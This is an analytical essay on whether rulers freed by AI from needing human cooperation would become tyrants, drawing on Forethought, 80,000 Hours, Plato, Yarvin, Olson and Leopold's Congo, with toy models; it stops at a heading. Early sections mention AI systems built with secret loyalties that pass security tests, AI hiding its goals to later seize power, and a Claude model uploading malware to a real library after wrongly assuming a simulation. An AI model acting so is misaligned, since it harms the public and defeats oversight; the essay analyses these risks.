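# Would rulers freed from all constraints choose tyranny?

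## What does the argument about unconstrained rulers assume?

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often warn that it could make tyranny permanent. They point out that every ruler needs people to serve as soldiers, process tax returns and keep the power stations running, and that each of those people can refuse. If machines did all of that work, a ruler would no longer have to worry about refusals, and these writers fear that oppression without limit would follow. In this report, this reasoning is called the constraint-removal argument.

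A *constraint* is anything that makes a ruler pay for mistreating people. Revolt is one, and so are disobedience, lost revenue, rivals, courts and public exposure. Many constraints work only because of rulers' *dependence on human cooperation*, their need for people who fight, administer, work and pay taxes. An *unconstrained ruler* is a person or small group whom nobody else can punish, replace or refuse. With those terms in hand, the argument goes like this:

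1. Rulers have always needed the cooperation of many people.
2. Those people can refuse, and the prospect of refusal has limited what rulers do.
3. AI systems could replace the soldiers, the officials and the workers.
4. So a ruler who controlled such systems could oppress people without limit.
5. So lasting tyranny follows.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives a compact version of the argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He writes that today's autocracies can be only as repressive as the people who carry out their orders will tolerate, while AI-enabled autocracies "would not have such limits". That is a claim about what such governments could do, as are Steps 1 to 4. Step 5 is a claim about what someone will do, so it doesn't follow from the others without a further premise about what the ruler wants.

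### How AI is supposed to end the dependence

The research organisation Forethought makes the most detailed case for step 3 in its report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which describes how one person or a small group could use AI to seize a state. The report is about AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. Forethought considered such AI far beyond the systems of April 2025.

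Soldiers are the central case because a coup today needs troops who will go along with it. According to Forethought, military coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. Autonomous drones and robots have no such loyalty unless someone builds it in. If they are designed to put one person's orders above the law, they will obey when that person orders a coup. They would not have to replace the whole army, since a few battalions have been enough in past coups where they could keep other forces from intervening.

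Forethought expects pressure to make AI systems follow the law, so it does not expect them to be slavishly loyal to leaders by default. It describes several ways that pressure could fail. A head of state could insist, as commander-in-chief, that military systems obey him, and in the rush to match a foreign rival, nobody might decide whether the systems should follow the law or the commander when the two conflict. The head of an AI company could give systems a secret loyalty, so that they pass every security test and enter military service while answering to someone outside the chain of command.

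Once in power, the same ruler could use AI workers to break a strike or a campaign of civil disobedience. He could also replace the allies who helped him to power. This may be the larger change, because even dictators who ignore the public have had to keep an inner circle content. Forethought concludes only that such a concentration of power "could lead to atrocities".

*Extreme power concentration*, a profile by 80,000 Hours, which advises people on which problems to work on, gives more attention to the economic half of step 3. Large projects have so far needed large workforces (the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak), so whoever runs one has had to persuade many people that it is at least acceptable. Governments also have a selfish reason to look after their citizens: happier and healthier people work better, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. That reason would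 disappear if AI companies supplied nearly all of a government's revenue.

The word "lasting" in step 5 needs its own support. In a separate article on what it calls stable totalitarianism, 80,000 Hours attributes the end of every past totalitarian regime to outside forces, internal resistance or gradual changes in values. AI might counter all three. It could win wars, monitor dissidents, and solve the problem of succession by continuing to pursue a dictator's goals after his death. The result would be *lock-in*, a state in which a ruler's choices about society can no longer be undone.

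Anthropic accepts the first three steps. In January 2026 it published a constitution for Claude, its family of AI models, which it uses in training to shape how the models behave. Anthropic writes that people who tried to grab or entrench power illegitimately have needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to implement policies and citizens to comply, and that advanced AI could remove this check by making their cooperation unnecessary. It therefore asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that a power grab requires, and to refuse to help, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic. The passage is mostly about how people get and keep power. Anthropic is cautious about how they would then use it, writing that unchecked power "might get used in catastrophic ways".

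An AI that reliably refused would block step 3, because replacing people with it would not free the ruler from refusals. Nobody can promise that reliability yet. Neerav Kingsland, who works at Anthropic's internal think tank, told a Harvard audience in September 2026 that he would not claim Claude follows its constitution 100 percent of the time, according to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026). In one case, a Claude model wrongly concluded that it was working in a simulated internet and uploaded malware to a real software library. A ruler who can build his own systems also need not use a model that someone else trained to refuse.

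Unreliable machines are a problem for the ruler too. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that a regime cannot jail an AI agent or frighten it into compliance, so the "machine loyalty" the regime relies on may not be loyalty at all. Forethought also allows that a coup could succeed for a time with the help of AI systems that hide their real goals and later take power for themselves. This would hurt the ruler without obviously helping his subjects. Step 3 is therefore open to dispute. Even if it is true and the machines obey, step 5 still has to follow from step 4.

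### Tyranny and domination

*Tyranny* is rule that seriously harms or exploits the ruled for the ruler's own ends. *Domination* is being subject to another's unchecked power, whether or not the holder uses it to harm. The distinction matters here, though people often confuse the two and doing so has caused little harm for most of history.

A ruler can dominate her subjects without being a tyrant. Suppose a queen's army, police and courts are machines that obey only her. She builds good hospitals, leaves the newspapers alone and has never jailed a critic, and her subjects are healthy, rich and mostly fond of her. She still dominates them, because all of this lasts only as long as she wants it to. If she changed her mind, she could shut every newspaper within hours, and nobody could stop her or make her regret it.

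A ruler who acquired the powers in step 4 would dominate their subjects whatever the ruler's motives, because a ruler whom nobody can refuse has unchecked power by definition. Some philosophers hold that this is a serious wrong even under a kind master, and 80,000 Hours counts the political disempowerment of almost everyone as a loss even under a benevolent dictator. Someone who worries mainly about domination could therefore end the argument at step 4. But the warnings are usually also about atrocities and totalitarian nightmares, which the queen's subjects do not suffer.

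### The missing premise

In a toy model, a ruler chooses a level of mistreatment $h$. It benefits her by $B(h)$ and harms her by $C(h)$, through riots, desertions and lost taxes, so she picks the $h$ that makes $B(h) - C(h)$ largest. Steps 1 to 4 amount to the claim that $C$ has been large and that AI could bring it down to zero. If it did, she would pick the $h$ that makes $B(h)$ largest, but the steps don't establish what that $h$ is.

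If $B$ keeps rising with every additional cruelty, the ruler will go as far as she can. If $B$ is highest at $h = 0$, she never wanted to mistreat anyone, so removing the constraints changes nothing. Removing them may also shrink $B$, because part of the benefit of repression is protection from the people being repressed.

So the argument needs another premise between steps 4 and 5, something like *a ruler who would lose nothing by oppressing people will want to oppress them*. A weaker version might do, such as one that covers only some of the people likely to hold such power. Those who give the warning mostly leave the premise unstated or only suggest it through their choice of example. Amodei says that he worries about actors with the most access to AI, the most political power or an existing history of repression, and he puts the Chinese Communist Party first. The premise seems more plausible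 for a government that already represses people. But how a government acts when it has enemies to fear is imperfect evidence of how it would act without any.

In its article on stable totalitarianism, 80,000 Hours says there is a significant chance that AI will give someone the technical capacity to entrench their rule, and that the key question is whether anyone will try and succeed. On whether anyone will try, it says the future will probably contain totalitarian states, as the present does. Its "highly simplified" calculation puts the chance of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century below 1%, with a 5% chance of success for a dictator who has the means and makes the attempt. It is very unsure of these figures. They concern dictators who already want total control, so they don't show how a ruler without that wish would behave after acquiring the means.

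In its profile of power concentration, 80,000 Hours offers two reasons to expect tyranny, though it concedes that this part of its reasoning "feels more brittle" than the plain intuition against handing the future to a few people. The first is that people willing to seize power probably have other bad traits. The second is that power corrupts, by which it means that secure rulers would have no incentive to keep promoting most people's interests and would face no repercussions for abandoning those interests when they became inconvenient. As stated, the second reason is weaker than the claim that power corrupts, because having no incentive to help people is different from having an incentive to harm them. Whether people's interests are inconvenient also depends on what the ruler is trying to do, which is the question at issue.

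### Two kinds of motive

An *instrumental motive* is a reason to oppress people as a means to something else, such as safety or revenue. An *intrinsic motive*, such as cruelty, revenge, love of dominance or ideology, is a reason to oppress them for its own sake or for a cause. A dictator who jails a journalist because her next article might start a riot has an instrumental motive. If he jails her because she once mocked him, his motive is intrinsic. An unconstrained ruler would have no instrumental motive to oppress people, but could act on an intrinsic one without consequences to himself.

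Fear for one's own safety is the clearest case of a motive that depends on constraints. A ruler whom no one could overthrow would not need secret police to prevent it. The wish for revenue also depends on a constraint, in this case the need for other people's labor. A ruler who takes grain from peasants because someone has to grow it loses that reason when machines can do the work. Some instrumental motives are harder to remove, since a ruler might still want the land the peasants live on.

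Intrinsic motives don't depend on constraints, so a vengeful ruler remains vengeful when he is safe. Ideology doesn't quite fit the definition, because a fanatic harms people as a means to his cause. But he would still have that cause after his enemies were gone, so for this purpose ideology belongs with cruelty and revenge. 80,000 Hours similarly says that a leader with guaranteed power would have no rational incentive to torture dissidents or restrict speech, though spite and fanatical ideology would remain. It lists this among the arguments for optimism but does not find it especially compelling.

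Removing constraints therefore lets rulers oppress people without consequences, but it also removes many of their reasons to do so. Whether oppression becomes more or less likely depends on how much past oppression was instrumental, and on how common and strong the intrinsic motives are among the people who might gain power.

### The Ring of Gyges

Plato raised this question in *The Republic*, in the fourth century BC. His character Glaucon tells the story of Gyges, a shepherd serving the king of Lydia, who climbs into a chasm opened by an earthquake and takes a gold ring from a corpse. He later discovers that turning the ring's setting towards his palm makes him invisible, and turning it back makes him reappear. He then gets himself chosen as a messenger to the court, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the kingdom.

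Glaucon then imagines two such rings, one worn by a just man and the other by an unjust man. He claims they would act alike. No one, he says, has "such an iron nature" that he would leave other people's goods alone when he could take them safely, and anyone who did leave them alone would seem to the rest of us a wretched idiot, although we would praise him in public.

Glaucon supports this with a theory of where justice comes from. He says the best thing is to do wrong and escape punishment, and the worst is to suffer wrong without being able to retaliate. Most people can't get away with the first and fear the second, so they agree on laws as a compromise. A man strong enough to resist the agreement would be mad to accept it. On this theory, constraints produce justice, and an unconstrained ruler has no reason to join the agreement.

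Glaucon doesn't believe this himself and wants Socrates to refute it. Plato devotes much of the remaining dialogue to Socrates' attempt to prove that the just person is happier than the unjust one. In Book IX, Socrates describes the tyrant as a man who has more wants than anyone, cannot satisfy them, and is "beset with fear" all his life.

Glaucon makes a prediction (everyone with a ring would do wrong) and a judgement (they would be right to, because injustice pays). Socrates disputes the judgement. If he succeeds, a person who understood his own good would not use the ring, so the prediction is false of that person, though it could still be true of nearly everybody else. Also, a tyrant who lives in fear doesn't have the impunity that the ring would give him.

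Glaucon's examples also show which motives he had in mind. His ring-bearer steals from the market because other people have things he wants. A ruler whose machines can make anything would have little need to steal. But the ring-bearer also sleeps with whomever he likes and kills whomever he likes. Those desires are directed at other people, so no amount of wealth would remove them.

### Why all the evidence is indirect

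No historical ruler was fully unconstrained, so nobody has been able to run Glaucon's test on one. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that even totalitarian states have needed people to staff their security apparatus, and those people could question an order or refuse it. Anyone who wants to know how an unconstrained ruler would behave has to reason from rulers who faced some constraint.

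Neither psychologists nor historians can observe a person free of all constraints. Psychologists can give a volunteer power over a stranger's money for a few minutes, but the volunteer still has to live among police and neighbours afterwards. Historians can study kings whose rivals were weak, but even a weak rival is some constraint, and a king who trusts his guards still knows that they are armed.

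Extrapolating from these cases is risky because lightly and heavily constrained rulers differ only in degree, and both have something to fear. A ruler with no constraints would have nothing to fear, so motives that depend on fear should disappear, while any intrinsic motives would meet no resistance. A trend that holds across every ruler on record could therefore fail for an unconstrained ruler, who might be more or less tyrannical than the trend suggests.

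## Do rulers oppress because they are afraid?

If fear explains most recorded tyranny, a ruler whom nobody could overthrow might leave people alone, and the constraint-removal argument would fail at its last step. Versions of this view go back about 2,400 years.

### Hiero's guards

Xenophon, in *Hiero*, imagines a conversation set around 474 BC between the poet Simonides and Hiero, the despot of Syracuse. Hiero complains that his life is miserable because he is always in danger. Simonides replies that soldiers on campaign are in danger too, yet they post sentries and sleep well. Hiero answers that a despot's guards, unlike a city's sentries, don't fear the law. He says that despots hire their guards "like harvesters" (in the translation on Perseids), and that the guards could make far more money in a moment by killing the despot.

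Hiero cannot retire either, because he could never repay everyone he has robbed or serve all the prison terms he has imposed. His past crimes therefore give him a reason to stay in power, which means committing more.

The economist Ronald Wintrobe gave a related problem its modern name, the *dictator's dilemma*, in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). People who fear a ruler have reason to say that they love him, so the more they fear him, the less he can learn from their praise. He can't tell which of the officials who cheer him are waiting for a chance to remove him, and he could be safe without knowing it. If he responds by frightening everybody, he will learn even less from their praise.

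Wintrobe distinguished "tinpot" dictators, who want to stay in office and enjoy it, from totalitarian ones, who want as much power over people as they can get. If the population becomes more loyal, a tinpot can repress less and still stay in office, whereas a totalitarian ruler will use the extra loyalty to tighten his control. So the claim that safety makes rulers milder is true of tinpots, and anyone who applies it to a particular ruler has to show that he is one.

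### Yarvin's secure sovereign

Curtis Yarvin, a programmer who used to blog as Mencius Moldbug, holds a strong version of the fear view. In *Against political freedom* (2007), a post on his blog Unqualified Reservations, he claims that dictators are violent "because they have to be". A dictator, he says, sits on top of a pyramid of gangsters and has no recognised title that would make it impractical for an ambitious subordinate to replace him. Nobody in the pyramid is safe for long, so everybody takes what he can while he can. European monarchs had such a title, and Yarvin says that coups in the modern sense were very rare among them.

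Astral Codex Ten's *Moldbug Sold Out* collects later passages in which Yarvin applies this to the worst cases, Stalin and Mao. He says they assumed that everyone in the world wanted to kill them and take their jobs, and that this eventually became a self-fulfilling prophecy. He blames terror on "insecure primary title" and thinks absolute power would be peaceful if it were really absolute.

He proposes to make the sovereign secure against revolt by requiring a cryptographic code to fire any government weapon, down to small arms. In a mutiny, only the loyal units' guns would work. Plotting would be pointless, so the sovereign could let people think, say and write whatever they wanted, because "the state has no reason to care".

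Yarvin's argument also removes a constraint on the ruler, but it reaches the opposite conclusion. The locked guns free the ruler from needing the army's goodwill, as AI is supposed to, but Yarvin predicts free speech. Davidson (2025) similarly remarks in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* that someone who already ruled the world would have "less instrumental reason to mess others around".

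But Yarvin's sovereign is constrained. He runs the state as a company, which needs residents who are willing to live there and pay, and a board elected by the shareholders can dismiss him, using keys that override his own. Yarvin himself says that the financial logic that keeps such a state lawful doesn't apply to totalitarian states. So his case for good government depends on more than security, and his prediction doesn't apply to a ruler who has the codes but no board and no need for revenue.

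Singapore, which Yarvin admires, is also a problem for his argument. He believes that almost nobody there cares about antigovernment politics, yet he says that the state "works very hard, and very famously," to suppress it. He attributes this to the ruling party's origins in violent postcolonial street politics. He may well be right, but then a government can go on repressing people long after the danger has passed, and Yarvin gives no reason to think that a newly secure sovereign would relax any sooner.

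### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, answered Yarvin and his allies in Slate Star Codex's *The Anti-Reactionary FAQ*. (He later added a note saying that he no longer endorsed all of it, though he still thought many of the conclusions were correct.)

Yarvin had offered Elizabeth I as an example of a secure monarch who had no need to terrorise her subjects, because only death could remove her. Alexander replies that this makes security matter more to a queen, since a politician who loses power can retire to a country villa. Elizabeth had faced this danger before she took the throne, when her half-sister Mary put her in the Tower of London as a traitor after a nobleman raised an army on Elizabeth's behalf. As queen, Elizabeth had a secret police, allowed no newspapers, and made it a capital crime to defend the pope's authority over the English Church. Roman emperors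 were not secure either. Alexander counts only about thirty of eighty-four who died of even remotely natural causes.

This is a good answer to Yarvin's history, but it doesn't refute the claim that fear drives repression. Elizabeth was in danger and repressed people, as the claim predicts. Alexander's explanation of why older monarchies seem milder than modern police states also fits the claim. Before about 1600, he says, a peasant could do nothing to a knight, so kings worried about nobles and mostly ignored everyone else. Once any peasant with a gun could kill a soldier, kings had to worry about everyone. If he is right, an army of machines might make ordinary people harmless again, and a ruler might go back to ignoring them.

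Alexander also doubts that the locks would work. A hacker might break them. If the guns fire by default, mutineers can cut the communications network and keep shooting, but if the guns lock by default, an invader can cut the network and disarm the whole army. The locks also do nothing against guerrillas who bring their own weapons. This last objection is weaker against the AI version of the argument, in which the ruler's machines can also fight the guerrillas.

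The FAQ's strongest counterexample to the fear view is King Leopold of Belgium, whom Alexander cites to show that monarchs commit mass murder too. Leopold reigned over a mostly democratic and fairly pleasant country at home, but he ruled the Congo Free State directly. Slate Star Codex puts the number of Congolese who died there at between two and fifteen million. Leopold was in no danger from the Congolese, who had little means of attacking him in Belgium. His agents wanted ivory and rubber, and they used terror to make people collect them. The same man, presumably with the same character, did far more harm where nobody could hold him accountable.

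So fear can't be the only instrumental motive. But Leopold needed Congolese labour, and a ruler with machines wouldn't need anyone to tap rubber.

### A small model

A toy model helps show where the fear view is right and where it can be wrong. Its numbers are invented, so its results are not precise estimates.

Let $r$ be how much a ruler represses. Let $p$ be the threat of overthrow if he does nothing about it, $L$ what he would lose if it happened, $c$ what each unit of repression costs him, and $b$ how much he enjoys each unit for its own sake. He chooses the $r$ (zero or more) that minimises

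$$\frac{pL}{1+r} + (c-b)\,r$$

The first term is his expected loss from being overthrown, which shrinks as he represses more. The second is the price of repression, less whatever pleasure he gets from it. As long as $b$ is smaller than $c$, the best choice is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{pL}{c-b}} - 1$$

or zero if that comes out negative. With $L = 100$, this gives:

| Threat $p$ | Cost $c$ | Liking $b$ | Best $r$ |
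|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.04 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.04 | 0.01 | 0 | 19 |
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.05 | no limit |

The top three rows show the fear view. Repression falls with the threat and stops before the threat reaches zero, because the little safety it would still add doesn't justify it. In the fourth row the threat is just as low, but the ruler keeps repressing because he likes it. If $b$ is larger than $c$, he represses as much as he can even when the threat is zero.

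Yarvin's argument is about $p$, but automation also lowers $c$. Because it reduces both a motive for repression and the cost of repression, the outcome depends on which falls faster. In the fifth row, the threat is a ninth of what it was in the first and the cost is a hundredth, so the ruler represses nearly four times as much.

The last row seems to me the one to worry about.

If a ruler faces the old downside of 1 from repression, a liking for it of 0.05 would make almost no difference to what he does, and nobody watching him would notice it. Once the downside falls to 0.04, that liking alone is enough to make him repress. A ruler's mild record when repression had a large downside for him is therefore weak evidence about what he would do when it has almost none.

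The model leaves out some of what Hiero and Wintrobe describe. It treats repression as always making a ruler safer, but repression can also make enemies and lead them to hide. The threat $p$ also has to be the one the ruler believes he faces. If the true value is 0.04 but he believes it is 0.36, he will choose a repression level of 5 instead of 1.

### Threat and mass killing

In *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (2003), the political scientist Barbara Harff compared internal wars and regime collapses from the second half of the twentieth century that were followed by genocide or political mass murder with those that weren't. Nearly all the mass murders of the period happened during or just after such a crisis, and greater upheaval raised the risk, as the fear view predicts. So did autocracy, an earlier genocide and a ruling elite drawn from an ethnic minority. A minority elite fits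 the fear view, because it has more to lose. But Harff also found a higher risk where the rulers held an ideology that excluded some group, and such rulers might want to be rid of that group even if it posed no threat.

Her comparison can't show what secure rulers do, because it includes only crises. Her only evidence about secure rulers is that mass murder is rare outside crises. Even that is ambiguous, because those rulers had less to fear but would still have faced consequences for killing people, and either could explain the rarity.

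Benjamin Valentino reaches a similar view from case studies in *Final Solutions* (2004). He argues that small groups of leaders choose mass killing to achieve their goals, often after milder methods have failed. Sometimes the goal is to defeat a threat. With Paul Huth and Dylan Balch-Lindsay, he compared wars since 1945 and found that governments were more likely to kill civilians on a large scale when they faced guerrillas with strong popular support. In other cases, such as the collectivisation of farms under communist governments, the goal was to remake society, which a ruler could still want to do when he had no enemies left.

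In *Personalization of Power and Repression in Dictatorships* (2020), Erica Frantz, Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Joseph Wright and Xu Xu studied the shift of power from a dictator's allies to the dictator himself, which is closer to the loss of constraints. They measured this shift using signs such as whether he personally controlled the security services, and found that repression rose as he gained power.

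This finding contradicts the simplest version of the fear view, because a leader who has tamed his inner circle should feel safer. Yarvin could reply that such a leader is still a gangster among gangsters. He may also have more to lose (a higher $L$ in the model), since dictators who rule alone often end up dead, jailed or in exile. Or he may repress more because nobody is left to object (a lower $c$). A threat may also make a leader both grab power and repress. The finding doesn't show which explanation is right, but it is evidence against the idea that repression falls steadily as constraints are removed.

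### Stalin's Great Terror

By 1937, Joseph Stalin was about as secure as a ruler can be, with no rival in a position to replace him. He had expelled Leon Trotsky from the country, and Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev, who had once shared power with him, had been executed after a show trial. Over the next two years, his secret police shot hundreds of thousands of people, including marshals and much of the rest of the army's high command, and no general moved troops to stop them.

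Most of the victims had too little power to harm Stalin. The police filled regional quotas largely with former rich peasants, priests, petty criminals and members of minorities such as Poles and Germans.

Some historians nevertheless think Stalin was afraid. Oleg Khlevniuk argues that Stalin expected a war and wanted to destroy in advance anyone who might side with the invader. James Harris, in *The Great Fear* (2016), emphasises the bad information Stalin received. Informants exaggerated the plots against him, and interrogators tortured prisoners into confessing to more. If Harris is right, this was an extreme form of the dictator's dilemma, because Stalin's own repression produced the evidence that frightened him.

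The timing is a problem for the idea that fear of war set the level of killing. Stalin ended the mass operations in November 1938, when war was closer than when they began. Perhaps he thought the job was done, or that the damage was too great. Slate Star Codex describes his conduct as "counterproductive paranoia" that went far beyond any rational attempt to keep his position. If so, his case supports the claim that fear drives terror but undermines the hope that safety would end it, since he was already safe from nearly everyone he killed.

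### Mao's Cultural Revolution

Mao Zedong had better reason to worry in 1966. His Great Leap Forward had led to a famine that killed tens of millions, and afterwards he had left much of the daily running of China to Liu Shaoqi, the head of state, and Deng Xiaoping. Liu had said openly that human error had caused much of the damage. In the Soviet Union, Nikita Khrushchev had denounced the dead Stalin, and Khrushchev's colleagues had removed him from power in 1964. Mao could imagine his colleagues removing him too, or a successor denouncing him after his death.

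But Mao was not close to losing power. Lin Biao, the defence minister, was loyal to him at the time, and no colleague could match Mao's personality cult. When Mao turned on Liu, Liu fell with hardly any resistance and later died in custody. There is no good evidence that Liu had been planning a coup. The more serious danger came from Lin, whom Mao had promoted and who became his chosen successor. In 1971 Lin died in a plane crash while fleeing the country, after what the Chinese government described as a plot to assassinate Mao.

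Mao doesn't seem to have acted mainly to keep himself safe. He urged students to attack officials of his own party, and the disorder grew until he had to rely on the army to contain it. He said he was fighting "revisionism", the slide back towards capitalism that he saw in the Soviet Union. He feared it partly for his own sake and partly for the sake of the revolution after his death, and the two fears are hard to separate. Protecting him from personal harm would not have relieved the second.

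### Would a safe ruler feel safe?

Yarvin's prediction requires a ruler who believes that he is secure. Obedient machines would resolve Hiero's complaint about his guards, since nobody could bribe them. But a ruler who can't check the software himself has to trust the people who can, and he would worry about the secret loyalties that Forethought describes. He might purge his engineers as Stalin purged his generals, but fear of a few hundred specialists would give him no reason to terrorise millions of farmers.

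Better surveillance might also weaken the dictator's dilemma. With accurate information, Stalin would have had less reason to shoot people who were no threat to him, but he would also have known exactly who despised him. If those people couldn't harm him, he would have had no reason to hurt them out of fear, and their fate would have depended on whether he could tolerate being despised.

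## What happens to people a ruler no longer needs?

Rulers have a reason to hurt people they fear, but they also have a reason to look after people they need. A king who wants taxes will keep bandits off the roads even if he doesn't care whether his subjects are happy. If machines supply his income instead, he loses that reason to protect his subjects, and this could harm them more than they benefit from his no longer fearing them.

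### The owner of the country

In *Of the Several Kinds of Commonwealth by Institution*, a chapter of *Leviathan*, Hobbes (1651) gives an early version of the theory that self-interest makes rulers serve their subjects. He argues that anyone who governs also has private interests, and mostly puts them first when they conflict with the public interest. So people should want a government in which the two coincide, which Hobbes thinks is monarchy, because a monarch's riches, power and honour "arise only from the riches, strength, and reputation of his subjects". A king whose subjects are starving can't raise much tax or win many wars, whereas a corrupt member of an assembly may gain more from a bribe than from his country's prosperity.

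Hobbes admits that a monarch can take everything one subject owns and give it to a flatterer, though he thinks assemblies are just as bad. His argument applies to subjects as a group, because robbing one of them leaves the king no poorer. It also depends heavily on the king's riches and power coming only from his subjects. If his riches and power came from somewhere else, he would still prefer his private interest, but it would no longer coincide with his subjects' interests.

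The economist Mancur Olson found the same idea in an account of a poor village in southern Italy, where a monarchist said that a king owns the country and so, like the owner of a house, fixes the wiring when it goes wrong. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, Olson (1993) tries to work out how much of this is true. He begins with Feng Yu-hsiang, a warlord in 1920s China who taxed people heavily and used his army against roving bandits. Most people in Feng's territory seem to have much preferred him to the bandits, and Olson asks why they would prefer a thief who stayed to thieves who moved on.

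Olson argues that a roving bandit takes everything because he won't be there for the next harvest. People who expect this don't plant much. A *stationary bandit*, who holds a territory and keeps other thieves out, does better by taking only part of each harvest, so that people keep planting. He also gains from a bigger harvest, so he will pay for order, roads and irrigation. Olson calls this stake an "encompassing interest" and compares such a ruler to a rancher who waters his cattle rather than to a wolf.

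Olson expects a ruler to set taxes at whatever rate brings in the most money, not to act out of fondness for his subjects. If the ruler thinks he will lose power soon, he may do better to seize their property now than to tax it for years. So Olson agrees with Yarvin that a secure ruler is better than an insecure one, but for a different reason, which is that a secure ruler expects to be in power to collect future taxes.

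### A model of public services

McGuire and Olson (1996) put the argument into mathematical form in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*. In their model, a ruler who receives a third of any rise in national income will keep spending on public services until the last dollar adds only three dollars to that income, because his third is then worth the dollar he spent.

A small example shows what automation does to this rule. Suppose that spending $G$ on schools, courts and clinics raises output by $20s\sqrt{G}$, where $s$ is the share of output that needs human labour. (The square root means that each extra unit of spending helps less than the one before.) The ruler takes half of all output, so he chooses $G$ to maximise

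$$10s\sqrt{G} - G$$

which gives $G = 25s^2$.

If people do all the work, $s = 1$ and the ruler spends 25. This raises output by 100, and his subjects keep half of that. The last unit he spends adds two units to output, as the rule requires for a ruler with a half share. His subjects would like him to spend more, since output minus the cost of the services is largest at $G = 100$, but they are still much better off than with no services.

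If machines do nine-tenths of the work, $s = 0.1$ and the ruler spends 0.25. This spending raises output by 1, of which his subjects keep 0.5. His need for their labour has fallen to a tenth of what it was, but his spending on them has fallen to a hundredth. Each unit of spending now earns him a tenth as much as before, so he cuts services until they are scarce enough for the next unit to pay for itself again.

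The ruler's wealth doesn't appear in the formula. If his machines made him a thousand times richer, he would still spend 0.25, because a bigger fortune doesn't make a clinic a better investment.

I made up the numbers and the square root, so the factor of 100 isn't a forecast. The model also leaves out services that the ruler would want for his machines and that people might get to use too, such as a power grid. It assumes the ruler is indifferent to his subjects.

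### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) apply this reasoning to AI at length in *The Intelligence Curse*. Like 80,000 Hours, they argue that AI would remove governments' financial reason to look after people, and they extend the argument to companies. The only other reason they see for looking after people is that people can vote or threaten to revolt.

*The Intelligence Curse* takes its name from the *resource curse*, the tendency of countries with plenty of oil or minerals to grow more slowly and stay poorer than countries with more varied economies. A *rentier state* lives on income from such a resource instead of on its citizens' taxes. Better schools don't bring it more money, so it needs to spend only enough to extract and export the oil. The paper predicts that AI would be worse than oil. Oil runs out, which gives a government some reason to prepare its people for other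 work, and an oil state still needs people to staff its ministries and army.

Drago and Laine add that generous states would be at a competitive disadvantage. If one country taxed its AI companies to pay everyone an income, it could fall behind a country that put the money into more AI. That seems right for a world of rival states, but an unconstrained ruler has no rivals to fall behind, so competition would give him no reason to withhold the income.

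The argument implies that rulers would neglect people they no longer need. The ruler in the model cuts the school budget from 25 to 0.25, but nothing in the model gives him a reason to arrest the teachers. He even loses a reason to force people to work. The worst outcome Drago and Laine describe in this argument is that people can't earn enough to live on and nobody saves them. That would be a catastrophe, but the argument doesn't show that rulers would build prison camps.

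The harm from neglect would depend on what people have left. *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy* (Azfar and McGuire, 2001) models a self-interested autocrat who lets a democratic local government raise its own taxes and provide its own services. In the model, the local government does neither. The autocrat provides fewer services than the locals want, but his taxes are already so high that raising them further would cost people more than the extra services are worth.

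A ruler with no use for his subjects' money might not bother to tax them. Villagers could then pay for their own school and trade with each other, much as people do now. But they would need land, water and electricity, and so would the ruler's machines. Covering the farmland in solar panels and letting the farmers starve would be tyranny, even if he never thought about them. If he left them the land, they would be dominated but not tyrannised, and they might live quite well.

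### Leopold's two countries

The Italian villager thought that a man who owned a country would look after it. Leopold II of Belgium owned the Congo Free State as his personal property from 1885 to 1908.

Bueno de Mesquita (2007), in *Leopold II and the Selectorate*, treats Leopold's two reigns as a natural experiment. He theorizes that every leader depends on a *winning coalition*, the people whose support he needs to stay in power. If the coalition is large, bribing all its members costs too much, so the leader provides things that everyone enjoys, such as safe streets and a growing economy. If it is small, he can pay its members privately, neglect everybody else and keep the rest of the money.

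In Belgium, Leopold had to work with governments that depended on an elected parliament. He supported a large public works programme in 1886, and in 1889 he backed a law that banned hiring children under twelve and limited older children to a twelve-hour day, which was progressive at the time. In the Congo he needed only hired gunmen. He set rubber quotas and paid his police force, the Force Publique, largely by commission. It met the quotas by beating, maiming and killing people. He built roads only where they helped get rubber to market, and he sent the colony almost no goods except weapons for the police.

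Bueno de Mesquita concludes that Leopold's rule in the Congo reflected his character more closely than his rule in Belgium, because in the Congo he could choose how to rule. The Belgian record is weak evidence of benevolence, because Leopold openly regretted that the constitution limited his power, and he shared the credit for the reforms with politicians who had voters to please.

Another possible explanation is racism, since Leopold may have cared less about Africans. To test this, Bueno de Mesquita looks at Mobutu Sese Seko, who took power in the Congo in 1965, renamed it Zaire and ruled it for 32 years. Mobutu was Congolese. He also depended on a small group of supporters, and he got much of his revenue from copper and foreign aid rather than from taxing people's work. He stole so much that writers have credited him with inspiring the word "kleptocracy". Zaire stayed poor even by African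 standards, and torture there was worse than the African average. Mobutu's rule shows that a ruler can treat the same country very badly without racism, though racism may still have made a difference to Leopold.

Drago and Laine could cite Mobutu's neglect as support for their argument. The torture needs another explanation, and he did have rivals to fear. Leopold fits their argument less well, because he needed the Congolese for the enormous amount of labour that gathering wild rubber took. He didn't need them to be healthy or educated, since his men could get the rubber by force. In terms of the model, $s$ was close to 1, but public services did little to raise output.

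The theory that self-interest protects subjects holds only if the ruler needs their labour and they work better when he treats them well. The second condition is probably true of engineers, but it was not true of the people who gathered rubber for Leopold at gunpoint. Leopold may also have been in a hurry, because he knew, according to Adam Hochschild's *King Leopold's Ghost* (1998), that the price of rubber would fall once the trees on plantations elsewhere matured. That would fit Olson's account of a bandit who takes all he can because he doesn't expect another harvest.

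Leopold's rule is a poor guide to what happens to people a ruler doesn't need, because the Congolese would have been better off without his interest in them.

### Where the oil money goes

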